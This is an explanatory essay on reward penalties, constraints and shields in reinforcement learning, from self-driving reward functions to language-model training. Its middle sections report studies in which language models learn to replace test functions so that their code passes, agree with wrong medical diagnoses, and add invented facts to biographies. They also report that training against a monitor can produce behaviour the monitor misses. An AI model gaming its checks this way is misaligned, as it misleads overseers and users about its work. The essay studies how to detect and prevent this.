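Knox and colleagues used the same reasoning to test published reward functions for self-driving cars. They examined ten papers closely and could do the calculation for nine. They first compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the drive that crashed a higher total reward than staying parked.

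They then calculated how often a car could crash before driving became no better than staying parked. If staying parked is worth 0, a successful trip is worth S and a crash halfway has a negative total of −K, the break-even distance is

kilometres per crash = (K/S + 0.5) × length of the trip

For example, if a completed 10-kilometre trip earns a total reward of 10 and a trip that ends in a crash earns −15, the break-even distance between crashes is 20 kilometres. A car that crashes every 21 kilometres would therefore earn more reward than one that never leaves its parking space. Raising the break-even distance to a million kilometres would require a total reward of about −1 million for a trip that ends in a crash.

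Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still count as acceptable. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate: Knox and colleagues multiplied the teenage crash rate by 37. Their calculation also ignores discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. One of the nine papers concerned a racing video game. The papers date from 2017 to 2020, so newer reward functions may do better. But the gap is too large for moderate errors in the estimates to close.

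These penalties are probably low because designers choose them by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward this way until the agent learned to drive satisfactorily. An untrained car crashes often, so a penalty that reflects the real harm of a crash can make staying parked the best choice. In the two-route problem, an agent with a 50% risk on the long route stops moving once P exceeds 14.6. But for the agent to stay put whenever the risk is above one in a million, P has to be about 7.29 million.

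### Penalties that stop the agent from acting

Knox and colleagues suggest two ways to use a large penalty without paralysing the agent. Designers can start with a policy that already drives well enough, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its full value as the agent improves. The penalty-trained quadrotor in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* started from a policy that could already follow a flight path, to avoid poor initial exploration.

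*Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) describes the same dilemma: low collision penalties can make an agent reckless, while high ones can discourage it from exploring. In the paper's maze, the agent gets 10 for reaching a target and loses 10 for touching a wall or a hole. It also loses 0.01 at each step, plus 0.01 times its distance from the target. An agent that stands still at a distance of 1 for a full 100-step episode therefore loses 2. If we ignore discounting and the small losses along the way, moving is better than standing still only if the agent reaches the target in more than 40% of attempts. If the collision penalty were 100, it would have to succeed in more than 89% of attempts, which is far beyond an untrained agent.

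Trying several penalties doesn't always reveal a good compromise. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an undated page, describes experiments in SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles in which the agent can disturb patterns of living cells by accident. The penalty was a coefficient λ multiplied by the size of these side effects. The experimenters tried a range of values on three tasks:

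- **Removing patterns.** Changing λ made little difference while it was small. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell almost to zero because the agent gave up on the task. Safety improved only after performance had fallen, and at intermediate values both were poor.
- **Creating patterns.** Agents could earn a moderately high reward or cause few side effects, but not both. Every agent had a negative combined score, which is worse than doing nothing.
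- **Finding an exit.** Larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but they remained substantial. No agent reliably learned to walk through the robust yellow patterns and avoid the fragile green ones.

The combined score gives up to 75 points for reward and up to 25 for finishing quickly, and subtracts 200 times the side effects. An agent that earns the full reward but uses all its time therefore scores below zero if its side effects exceed 0.375. The negative scores are partly due to the heavy weight this formula puts on safety.

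Poor safety at intermediate penalties suggests a failure of learning, because raising a penalty can never make an *optimal* policy raise more flags. Suppose policy A is optimal at penalty p and policy B at a larger penalty p′. If G is a policy's return before penalties and N its expected number of flags, discounted as before, then

G_A − pN_A ≥ G_B − pN_B  and  G_B − p′N_B ≥ G_A − p′N_A

Adding the two inequalities gives (p′ − p)(N_A − N_B) ≥ 0, so B raises no more flags than A.

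Language models show a similar trade-off. In *TherapyGym* (2026), a model was trained as a therapy chatbot with a penalty λ for unsafe replies. The rate of safety violations was 0.43 without the penalty and 0.13 with λ = 0.1. Penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often made training unstable. The paper links this to total rewards becoming negative, but the chatbot was trained with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward, so the sign of the reward should not matter. More likely, the penalty outweighed differences in therapeutic skill between the answers.

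In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), a language model lost reward when the system that scored its answers was uncertain. A penalty weight of 10 worked well, but at 50 the model failed to explore or to learn a stable strategy. The penalty was for uncertainty rather than unsafe behaviour, but the training problem was similar.

Large penalties can also make the learning algorithm less reliable. Massiani and colleagues warn that they can cause numerical instability in neural networks, even though in theory they should be as high as possible. *CSPO* (2026) adds that large penalty weights can make training updates noisier and the resulting behaviour too cautious.

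Where a designer applies the penalty matters as well as its size. Dalal and colleagues tested this with a ball that followed a moving target and a spaceship that flew to a fixed one. Leaving the permitted area or touching a wall ended the episode. They penalised the agent for entering a band next to the boundary, and tried six band widths from 0.08 to 0.23. The penalty stayed at 1 for the ball, whose reward was at most 1 per step, and at 1,000 for the spaceship, whose reward for reaching its target was 1,000.

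A significant share of episodes ended in a violation at every width. The best width differed between the four versions of the tasks, with no clear pattern. Dalal and colleagues then compared the best width with a *safety layer*, a kind of shield that makes the smallest change to an action that its model predicts will keep the agent within limits. Agents with the safety layer had no violations in any of the ten training runs per task. They also learned faster, and they were the only ones that learned to reach the target reliably in the spaceship tasks.

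This is strong evidence for the safety layer on these tasks, but it doesn't show that every penalty would fail, because Dalal and colleagues did not vary the penalty's size. The safety layer also had the advantage of a model already trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Some of those episodes could end in violations, which the reported zero doesn't include.

### Ending the episode to escape further penalties

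The spaceship's penalty may also have encouraged crashes. Suppose the ship is already inside the penalised band and needs three steps to get out, but only one to hit the wall. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties on the way out total about 2,970. Even if the ship reaches the target on the next step, its total return is about −2,000. Hitting the wall at once returns −1,000, so crashing gives the higher return. Dalal and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they report that penalised ships had highly negative returns.

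Hamilton and colleagues guarded against the same incentive in their pendulum task. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for it with a simple task in which an agent can keep moving between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Every reward is −1 in one version of the task and +1 in the other. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that idealised agents also seek or avoid death depending on the sign of their rewards.

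The penalty for a violation that ends the episode must therefore be larger than the discounted total of the penalties the agent avoids by ending it. If every further step carries a penalty of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the discounted penalties for continuing forever add up to 10, so the penalty for the final violation must exceed 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, it must exceed 100.

When rewards are positive, ending the episode has the opposite effect. *DeepMimic* (2018) trained simulated characters to move like people. If a character's head or torso touched the ground, the episode ended and the character received no further reward, which discouraged falling. Ending the episode also kept the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground.

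The lost reward acts as a penalty, as in Chane-Sane and colleagues' method, but here the designer may never have intended it. In the two-route problem, ending the episode at the flagged action in effect gives the agent a penalty of 9, even if p is 0.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports this problem in agents that a human expert could stop. When the program treated each stop as the end of the episode, the agents learned to avoid interventions above all else and their success rate collapsed, even when interventions carried no penalty. The fix was to end the episode but still count the estimated value of the next state, as if the task had continued. In the two-route problem, this restores the short route's return to 9 − p, so the size of the penalty again depends only on p.

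## What happens when the flag does not match what is unsafe?

A penalty lowers the reward when an action is flagged, whether or not anything unsafe has happened. The agent therefore learns to avoid flags, which is as good as avoiding harm only if the flagged actions are the unsafe ones. The table shows four ways the flag can fail to match what is unsafe, using the two-route problem with a penalty of 2 on flagged actions. That penalty would be large enough to make the agent take the long route if the flag were correct.

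| Mismatch | Change to the two-route problem | What the optimal policy does | Would a larger penalty help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought to flag the harm | The long route crosses a rug and dirties it | Takes the long route and dirties the rug | No |
| The flag misses some of the harm | It catches the short route on only half of all trips, at random | Takes the short route, which now returns 8 | Yes, above 3.42 |
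| The flag marks harmless actions | It also marks the first step of the long route | Takes the short route, 7 against 5.29 | No |
| Training moves the agent towards cases the flag covers badly | A second unsafe short cut returns 8.5 and never raises a flag | Takes the second short cut | No |

In the first row, the penalty causes the damage to the rug, because the agent would have taken the short route without the penalty. In the last row, flags fall from one per trip to none while violations stay at one per trip, so a designer who counted only flags would conclude that the penalty had worked perfectly.

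### Harms nobody thought to flag

A *negative side effect* is an unwanted result of an agent's actions that its designers left out of their model of the task. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model covers the box and the time taken but not the effect of pushing the box over a rug, so the robot may push the box over the rug and dirty the rug.

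They argue that designers can't list all such side effects in advance. Whether a side effect occurs depends on the agent's path and the environment it ends up working in, and how bad it is depends on the user. A designer in a laboratory doesn't know that environment or that user. One household, for example, may not mind a dirty rug if keeping it clean makes the task take ten times as long.

The agent can instead learn the penalty after deployment. It collects feedback from people or from its own exploration, fits a model that predicts the penalty in similar situations, and plans again with that penalty included. A setting called the *slack* limits how much task reward the agent may give up to avoid side effects. In the two-route problem, the agent could take the long route only if the slack were at least 1.71.

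This approach has two limits. The agent can't learn to avoid something its inputs don't capture, such as a rug that a robot can't detect. Much of the feedback also comes after the damage, so Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict the method to harms that are undesirable but not catastrophic. They also propose having a person change the environment, for example by moving the rug, which can remove even side effects that no policy could have avoided.

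Another way to cover unlisted harms is to penalise every change from some baseline state. The designer then doesn't have to think of rugs in advance, but the penalty may punish good side effects, such as wiping up a spill on the way. The result depends heavily on which baseline the designer picks and how the program measures change. A later method tries to infer what people care about from the initial state, assuming they have already arranged their surroundings to their liking.

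Developers of large language models also face unlisted harms. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. No penalty could have targeted these failures before someone noticed them. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures.

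### A model that could rewrite its own tests

*Reward hacking* means earning reward in ways the designer did not intend. The original reward encourages this behaviour, so the designer subtracts a penalty wherever a classifier detects it. Wong, Engels and Nanda tested how well such penalties work on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (ICML 2026).

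The model had to solve medium and hard programming problems. As in Wu and Tang's coding task, it received a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing the tests, and it could exploit a loophole by replacing the test function. An answer that passed only the model's own version of the tests counted as a hack. The prompt named the function but didn't explain the loophole.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In the first round, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run without an intervention. After 200 steps, it hacked on 79% of test problems, and on another 14% it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests.

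### Penalising flagged answers or leaving them out

Engineers can use a flag during training in two ways. They can subtract a penalty from the reward of a flagged answer, or they can *screen* the answer, which means removing it from the update so that the model learns nothing from it directly. Wong and colleagues trained with GRPO, which compares the answers in a group. Suppose a group contains one hack, one correct answer and two wrong ones, all of which compile. Their advantages are:

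| | Hack | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Penalty of 3 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Screening | Not used | +1.41 | −0.71 |

The standard penalty in these experiments is 3, which cancels the reward for passing the tests, so a hack earns the same reward as a wrong answer. This discourages hacking when the group contains a correct answer, whereas screening only removes the incentive to hack. If a group has no correct answer, all the rewards are 0.5 with either method, and the model learns nothing from that group. A penalty of 4 would discourage the hack there too.

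The first round used four kinds of flag, with three training runs per setting:

- the true labels, which came from running the original tests
- the true labels with 10% or 30% of them flipped at random
- a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations
- a *judge*, here the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the answer

With the true labels, hacking stayed at about 0% under a penalty and 0.9% under screening. Both groups of models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

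Less accurate flags gave mixed results. The probe was right about 80% of the time during training, and no penalised run learned to hack, but one of the three screened runs did. With 10% of the labels flipped, one of the three penalised runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. The judge caught about 85–95% of hacks but was right only about half the time. Penalties based on it still gave some protection, but two of the three screened runs learned to hack. In both cases the models also learned less about programming.

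Overall, hacking exceeded 20% in four screened runs but only one penalised run. However, penalties hurt task performance slightly more, with screened models solving about 2.3 percentage points more problems at the same flag accuracy. Neither comparison is precise, because there were three runs per setting.

Two other studies support the finding that penalties work when the flag is accurate. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, examined whether a larger model that learns to hack goes on to misbehave in other ways. Penalising accurately labelled hacks was effective against this wider misbehaviour. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested a fixed penalty on a Qwen2.5-7B model that earlier training had made prone to hacking. Hacking stayed below 20%, and real task performance kept improving. But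 the penalty relied on knowing during training which answers were hacks, and designers often don't know this.

### More runs and more realistic flags

The larger study used ten runs per setting and 400 training steps. The original probe had learned from hacks on the same programming task. The larger study replaced it with one trained on other examples of deception and flattery, which is closer to the situation of a designer who doesn't yet know what the hack will look like. The table shows how well the flags worked on labelled answers before training.

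| Flag | Accuracy | Hacks caught | Other answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on other data | 76% | 51% | 9.6% |
| Judge: Qwen3 235B | 86% | 67% | 3.5% |
| Judge: GLM 5.1 | 85% | 67% | 4.2% |
| Judge: DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87% | 84% | 11.1% |
| Judge: Kimi K2.5 | 92% | 87% | 4.7% |
| Probe trained on hacks from this task | 94% | 92% | about 5% |

When penalties were based on the first probe or on Qwen3 235B, models still learned to hack in most runs. Models trained against the Qwen3 235B judge solved 12.7% of problems afterwards, barely more than before training. Those trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% and hacked less, although the two judges had almost identical accuracy on a fixed set of answers beforehand. That accuracy was therefore a poor guide to a judge's usefulness in training.

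Screening with the true labels also failed in four of the ten runs, even though it removed every hack. An answer counted as a hack only if it replaced the tests, passed the replacement and failed the original tests. The labels matched this definition perfectly, but they did not flag answers that replaced the tests and also solved the problem, or failed attempts to replace the tests. These answers stayed in the training data, so the model kept learning to replace the tests.

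Wong and colleagues therefore recommend pairing screening with a flag that is deliberately too broad, so that it also removes many of the attempts. They now prefer screening to penalties when the flag is a probe, although penalties did better in the first round. Screening brought no benefit with judges. So far, the better choice seems to depend on the kind of flag.

### How much error can a penalty tolerate?

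If a flag's errors are random, a larger penalty can compensate for them. Suppose it catches a share c of unsafe actions and wrongly marks a share f of safe ones. The average penalty is then cp for an unsafe action and fp for a safe one. If the unsafe action would earn more reward by an amount g, the safe action becomes the better choice when

p > g / (c − f)

In the two-route problem, g is 1.71. A flag that is right 90% of the time in both cases needs a penalty above 2.14, and one that is right 70% of the time needs a penalty above 4.28. A flag that is right 50% of the time is no better than chance, so no penalty is large enough.

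In the programming task, a successful hack always earns the 3 points for passing the tests, while an honest attempt earns them only if it solves the problem. If the model solves a share s of problems, the gain from hacking is 3(1 − s). The penalty must then exceed these amounts:

| Accuracy of the flag | Model solves 0% | Solves 20% | Solves 35% | Solves 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.95 | 1.53 |
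| 90% | 3.75 | 3 | 2.44 | 1.91 |
| 70% | 7.5 | 6 | 4.88 | 3.83 |
| 50% | None is enough | None is enough | None is enough | None is enough |

These are averages, and GRPO's comparisons within each group complicate them, but they fit several results. At the start of training, the model solved about 20% of the standard problems. With a 90% accurate flag, the penalty of 3 was therefore right at the threshold, which may explain why one of the three runs in the first round failed. On problems the model can't solve at all, the threshold is 3.75. After examining the failed run, the researchers suggested raising the penalty to 4.

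The table also suggests that easier problems help because a model that can earn the reward by solving them has less to gain from hacking. Without any flag, the model learned to hack in every run on the standard problems, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set, where it could solve 49% of the problems at the start of training. Doubling the length of training on the easier set made almost no difference, so the lower rate was not just due to hacking taking longer to appear.

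### Errors that follow a pattern

The formula fails when the errors aren't random. Suppose a flag catches 90% of unsafe actions because it always catches nine kinds and never catches the tenth. Its average accuracy is the same as if it missed a random tenth of cases, but the tenth kind carries no penalty, whatever the value of p. If that kind also earns high reward, training will favour it. A penalty therefore works only if the flag's errors are independent of what earns reward.

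Wong and colleagues simulated inaccurate flags by flipping true labels at random. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these flags prevented hacking and preserved performance as well as or better than real probes and judges that were at least as accurate. This is good evidence that the pattern of errors matters as well as their number. More generally, training against a monitor can produce behaviour that the monitor misses.

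The flag may also come from a detector trained on examples unlike those the model produces during training. In another of their tasks, the model wrote short biographies and learned to add invented facts because the reward gave too much weight to detail. A probe trained to detect false statements caught 68% of them in labelled answers, but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training.

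One response is to update the flag as the agent changes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes Dynalize, a method that looks for new unwanted patterns during training and adds penalties for them. In clinical counselling and creative writing, it allowed longer training and produced better answers than the original reward alone. But it can penalise a pattern only after the pattern has appeared in the model's answers, so it can't prevent the first cases.

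Other developers try to remove opportunities to hack, so they depend less on a flag. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model from Xiaomi, describes keeping leaked solutions out of coding environments, then searching the environments for remaining exploits. The search found many that the usual clean-up had missed. Closing a loophole is safer than penalising its use, but someone also has to find it first.

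*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a training term that limits how far the model's predictions about the prompt text can drift from the original model's, while leaving its answers free to change. This method uses no flag and doesn't change the reward, so it is an alternative to a penalty. Hacking stayed below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%.

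### When false flags are worth accepting

A designer can usually make a classifier stricter or more lenient by changing the score at which it raises a flag. Lowering that score catches more harm but also flags more harmless behaviour. Settings with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how useful the flag is, so the most accurate setting, which many engineers would look for, may not be the best one.

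A third task from Wong and colleagues shows this. The model answered patients' medical questions, each followed by a suggested diagnosis that was wrong half the time. A correct answer earned 1, and a wrong answer that agreed with the patient earned 0.5. Training made the model agree with wrong suggestions more often, although correct answers earned twice as much. The researchers compared two settings of the same probe:

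| Setting | Accuracy | Hacks caught (c) | Other answers flagged (f) | c − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 62% | 18% | 10% | 0.08 |
| Broad | 61% | 75% | 48% | 0.27 |

Accuracy is almost the same, but the broad setting separates hacks from other answers more than three times as well by the formula's measure. A penalty based on the original probe did not reduce hacking. Combining the broad setting, screening and easier questions reduced hacking by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. Performance fell by only 1.2 points. Removing any one of the three changes made the result worse, so the improvement did not come from the broad setting alone.

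False flags do more harm when the penalty is strong. In the programming task, some runs used a penalty proportional to the probe's score, at up to 6 points instead of the usual 3. In 40% of these runs, the model stopped solving problems and returned trivial code or nothing. An honest but wrong answer with a probe score of 0.5 earns 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, while an empty answer with a probe score of 0 earns 0. If most honest attempts raise the probe's score, giving up becomes the best choice, as it did for some of the robots and game-playing agents with large penalties. When the penalty was weak, the model learned to hack despite it.

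The improved judge worked well in both added tasks. It reduced hacking by 23.2 percentage points in the medical task, with no loss of performance, and by 86.2 points in the biographies. The improved probe reduced it by only 9 points in the biographies. The conference abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* says that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0%. The later full paper claims only that some interventions returned hacking to its level before training. That claim fits the results better, since the untrained model already agreed with some of the wrong diagnoses.

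These results make a reasonable case for using imperfect flags, but they come from one small model that answered without writing out its reasoning first. The researchers had also built the loopholes themselves and could label them exactly. They report that no intervention fully prevented hacking without affecting performance.

### Checking with a measure that training doesn't use

The researchers judged the result by the true labels rather than the flag, so they could tell that penalties were failing. An engineer needs a similar check, and it has to stay out of the reward. Otherwise the agent learns to satisfy the check too, and the check's errors matter in the same way as the flag's.

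For tasks without exact tests, people can review a sample of flagged and unflagged cases, as with the decision trees. They may need a large sample to find missed violations. If 2% of unflagged answers are violations, a reviewer needs to read about 150 unflagged answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. Using a second classifier takes less work, but it is a weaker check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

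The check also has to measure the harm itself, because a model can score well overall and still cause it. In the biography task, the model trained without a flag did better on the combined score for detail, correctness and quality, averaging 1.46 compared with 1.25 for the model trained with the improved judge. But the reference text supported only 11% of the claims in the first model's biographies, compared with 32% in the second's and 23% before training.

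## When is it better to use a constraint or to block the action?

A reward penalty lowers the reward for each flagged action, but it doesn't let the designer set how many are acceptable, and it can't stop one from happening. Constrained learning lets the designer set that limit directly, and a shield blocks an unsafe action before the agent carries it out. Both require more than a penalty does. Constrained learning needs a signal, separate from the reward, that tracks flagged actions, as well as changes to the training program, and a shield needs some knowledge of how the environment works.

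### Setting a limit instead of a price

In a constrained problem, every step has a reward r and a separate cost c, which might be 1 for a flagged action and 0 otherwise. If J_R is a policy's expected return and J_C its expected total cost, the task is to

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

where d is the limit. The standard method combines the two in a single expression, the *Lagrangian*, using a multiplier λ that is never negative:

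J_R − λ(J_C − d)

While λ stays fixed, λd is a constant, so the best policy is the one that maximises the reward r − λc. This is an additive penalty with λ in place of p. But the training program also adjusts λ as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is a step size. λ rises while the expected cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), published by Tessler and colleagues in 2019, trains the agent on r − λc and updates λ from the measured cost. It is in effect a reward penalty whose size adjusts automatically. If someone doubles the goal reward in the two-route problem, a fixed penalty of 2 stops working, but RCPO would keep raising λ until the agent changed its behaviour.

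ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes RCPO and repeats one of its experiments with PPO. A simulated two-legged robot had to run forwards while keeping the average torque on its motors below a limit. With λ fixed at 10 or 100, the robot applied no torque and stood still. With λ at 0 or 0.00001, it moved its legs fast and tumbled. With a learned λ, it walked steadily within the limit.

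The experiment also shows how hard it is to choose λ by hand. In the original paper, λ = 0.1 was enough to make the robot's reward slightly negative, but in the PPO version the robot still earned about 1,500 with λ = 1. The experimenters suggest that PPO was less sensitive to λ because it limits how far each update can change the policy. They also had to update λ faster than the policy, although the theory behind RCPO assumes the opposite.

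The printed code for the update seems to contain a mistake. The comment above it and the formula both subtract the limit from the cost, but the code subtracts a variable named after λ. If that variable holds λ, then λ settles at the average cost, whatever the limit is.

### What no fixed penalty can express

Suppose the designer of the two-route problem allows the flagged action in at most half of all runs, so d = 0.5. The best policy then takes each route with probability 0.5, and its expected return is (9 + 7.29)/2 = 8.145.

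No fixed penalty on the flagged action makes this policy the only optimal one. For any λ below 1.71, the best policy always takes the flagged route, and for any λ above 1.71 it never does. At exactly 1.71, every mixture of the two routes returns 7.29 after the penalty, so the even mixture is no better than any other.

Adjusting λ doesn't fully solve this. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.5, and the agent learns the best policy for the current λ before each update. The agent takes the flagged route in the first seven rounds, and λ rises by 0.25 each time. In the eighth round λ is 1.75, so the agent switches to the long route and λ falls back to 1.5. From then on the agent alternates, taking the flagged route in every run of one round and in no run of the next. It meets the limit on average, but neither policy is the right one. If training stops after a round in which the agent takes the flagged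 route, the deployed agent takes it every time.

An entropy bonus removes the difficulty here, because the probability of taking the flagged route then falls smoothly as λ rises and is one half at λ = 1.71. Mixing also matters less when the agent can adjust its behaviour in small steps, for example by driving slightly slower.

If the limit is zero, mixing is unnecessary, and any fixed penalty above 1.71 gives the right policy. An adaptive λ can't fall, because the cost is never below zero. This is harmless if the agent can avoid every violation. But if the long route has a 10% risk, as in an earlier example, λ keeps rising until it passes 72.9 and the agent stops moving. A constraint is therefore most useful when some cost is acceptable and the designer can state how much.

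### Objections to penalties and to multipliers

*CSPO* repeats the common objection that it is hard to choose the size of a penalty, and also criticises ordinary Lagrangian methods because they adjust λ late. The agent behaves unsafely while λ is still small, and by the time the agent has become safe, λ may have grown large enough to make it too cautious. The cost then swings above and below the limit, much as it does in the two-route problem.

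The proposed remedy adds an amount to λ whenever the cost is above the limit. This amount grows with the excess. It is smaller where a slight change in the policy would change the cost a lot, to avoid overshooting. It disappears once the cost is back within the limit, so it doesn't change the solution of the constrained problem.

The experiments covered nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs per method. The new method's average cost was within the limit on all nine, whereas a standard Lagrangian version of PPO exceeded it on four, by 0.5 to 5.5. On the HalfCheetah robot, a rival method, FOCOPS, returned 2,871 within the limit, compared with 2,008 for the new method. This contradicts the paper's claim that the new method consistently had the best returns on the running and walking tasks.

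The paper classes both IPO and EPO as penalty-based methods. IPO, whose penalty rises steeply as the cost approaches the limit, exceeded the limit on eight tasks. EPO, which uses a separate network to set its penalty, exceeded it on only one, by 0.2, but earned less reward than the new method on eight. Neither subtracts a fixed amount for each flagged action, so these results are little evidence about the simple penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' robot-navigation test is more relevant to that penalty. In that test, the robot kept crashing under two constrained methods even with a limit of zero.

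### Penalising only the cost above the limit

A fixed penalty can solve the constrained problem if it applies to the expected cost above the limit instead of to each flagged step. The agent then maximises

J_R − k · max(0, J_C − d)

for a fixed factor k. In the two-route problem, let x be the share of runs on the flagged route. Each increase in x is worth 1.71 times its size in return, and costs nothing until x reaches 0.5. Beyond that it costs k times its size. For any k above 1.71, the best choice is therefore exactly x = 0.5, with no need to find the right k precisely.

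*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) gives a guarantee of this kind. If k is at least as large as the multiplier λ at the solution of the constrained problem, any policy that training settles on solves that problem. The guarantee assumes *Slater's condition*, which here means that some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit. When costs can't be negative, no policy can keep the cost below a limit of zero, so the guarantee doesn't cover a ban on all violations.

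Their own penalty is a smoothed version of the formula. Below the limit it becomes a small bonus for staying safe, which levels off so that the agent doesn't become too cautious. This smoothing seems to conflict with the theorem. If w is the width of the smoothed part, the best share in the two-route problem becomes

x = 0.5 − w ln(k/1.71)

which is below 0.5 for every k above 1.71. With k = 3.42 and w = 0.1, the agent takes the flagged route in only 43% of runs. The error is on the safe side, and it is small when the limit is large compared with w. At a limit of 25 and a width of 1, doubling k in this way would lower the cost only to about 24.3. Hazra and colleagues also give a separate bound on how much their approximations can cost.

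Squaring the excess has the opposite effect. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, subtract β times the square of the excess. In the two-route problem, the best share is then 0.5 + 1.71/(2β), which is always slightly over the limit. Accordingly, they guarantee a policy that is nearly optimal and nearly within the limit. This guarantee applies to the final policy, whereas many earlier ones hold only for an average over training. They object that in such an average, safe behaviour in some rounds can cancel out violations in others, as happens when the agent alternates between the two routes. Their theory covers finite environments where the agent aims to explore as widely as possible within the limit, rather than to maximise a task reward.

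The table compares these penalties when the flagged route is allowed in half of all runs.

| Penalty | Share of runs on the flagged route | Return before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.70 per flagged action | 100% | 9 |
| 1.72 per flagged action | 0% | 7.29 |
| 3.42 × excess over the limit | 50% | 8.145 |
| 3.42 × excess, smoothed with w = 0.1 | 43% | 8.03 |
| 100 × excess squared | 50.9% | 8.16 |

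### A fixed penalty for language models

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) applies the unsmoothed formula to language models. One trained model scores how helpful an answer is, which serves as the reward, and another gives it a harm score between 0 and 1. The training objective is the expected reward minus a fixed λ times the amount by which expected harm exceeds the limit d. According to the paper's theorem, if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the optimal model's expected harm is at most d + ε, and its expected reward is at least as high as that of the best model whose expected harm is at most d.

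The bound on λ seems too small by a factor of 2 when rewards can be negative. Suppose d = 0 and the model can give only two answers, a harmless one with a reward of −1 and another with a reward of 1 and a harm score of 0.015. For ε = 0.01, the theorem allows λ = 100. The second answer then scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is higher than −1, so the model chooses it and exceeds the limit by more than ε. The bound is large enough if rewards run from 0 to R_max.

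In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate fixed λ and don't calculate R_max, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to the models they trained. People preferred their model to existing ones in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But Pandit and colleagues also replaced the older harm classifier, which had given a harm score of 0.80 to an answer that told the user to call a locksmith. The improvement may come from a better classifier as much as from the fixed penalty.

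Pandit and colleagues penalise a model only when its average harm exceeds a limit, d. If d is 1%, a model can give one completely harmful answer in every hundred without penalty. They describe harmlessness as "non-negotiable" under their method because violations always carry a penalty, but this is true only of the average. They acknowledge that the method enforces safety in expectation and not for each answer, and argue that a limit on every possible answer would make training brittle.

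These guarantees are therefore not evidence that a fixed deduction for each flagged action will meet a chosen limit. To penalise only the excess over the limit, the program must first estimate the average cost over many runs or answers. Each update then penalises flagged actions only if that average is over the limit. The proofs also apply to the best policy, or to one that training settles on, and a neural network may reach neither.

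### Blocking the action

A limit on expected cost still allows individual violations. If one violation could kill someone, the designer needs a shield. Control engineers call a similar device a *safety filter*, and it usually changes the action only as much as needed to keep the system safe.

A shield has to predict the outcome of each proposed action. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) explains that engineers build a classical shield from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment that includes only what matters for safety. The model often assumes the worst where the environment's real behaviour is uncertain. Such shields are therefore practical mainly in known environments or with simple rules.

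Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used a filter that predicts a small drone's movement. At each step, it searches for a sequence of motor commands that keeps the drone within its limits and ends in a region where a simple backup controller can keep it safe indefinitely. The filter needs an approximate model of the drone and an upper bound on the model's error. In simulation, it predicted 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead. Dalal and colleagues' safety layer is simpler, but it checks only the next step, so it can allow an action that makes a later violation unavoidable.

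Like a flag, a filter can't cover a harm that nobody thought to include.

### Why a protected agent can keep proposing unsafe actions

In the two-route problem, a shield that replaces the flagged action with the first step of the long route gives a return of 7.29 every time. But whether the agent learns to stop proposing the flagged action depends on what the program records after a correction:

| What the learner records | Value it learns for proposing the short route | Effect |
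|---|---|---|
| The proposed action, with the result of the replacement | 7.29 | The routes tie, so the agent has no reason to stop |
| The same, with a penalty p for the correction | 7.29 − p | The agent stops for any p above 0 |
| Only the replacement action | No change, so 9 if it learned this value before the shield | The agent keeps proposing it |
| The proposed action, with a value of 0 | 0 | The agent stops |

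An agent that keeps proposing unsafe actions is safe only while the shield works. The shield's constant corrections can also make the agent's movements jerky and inefficient.

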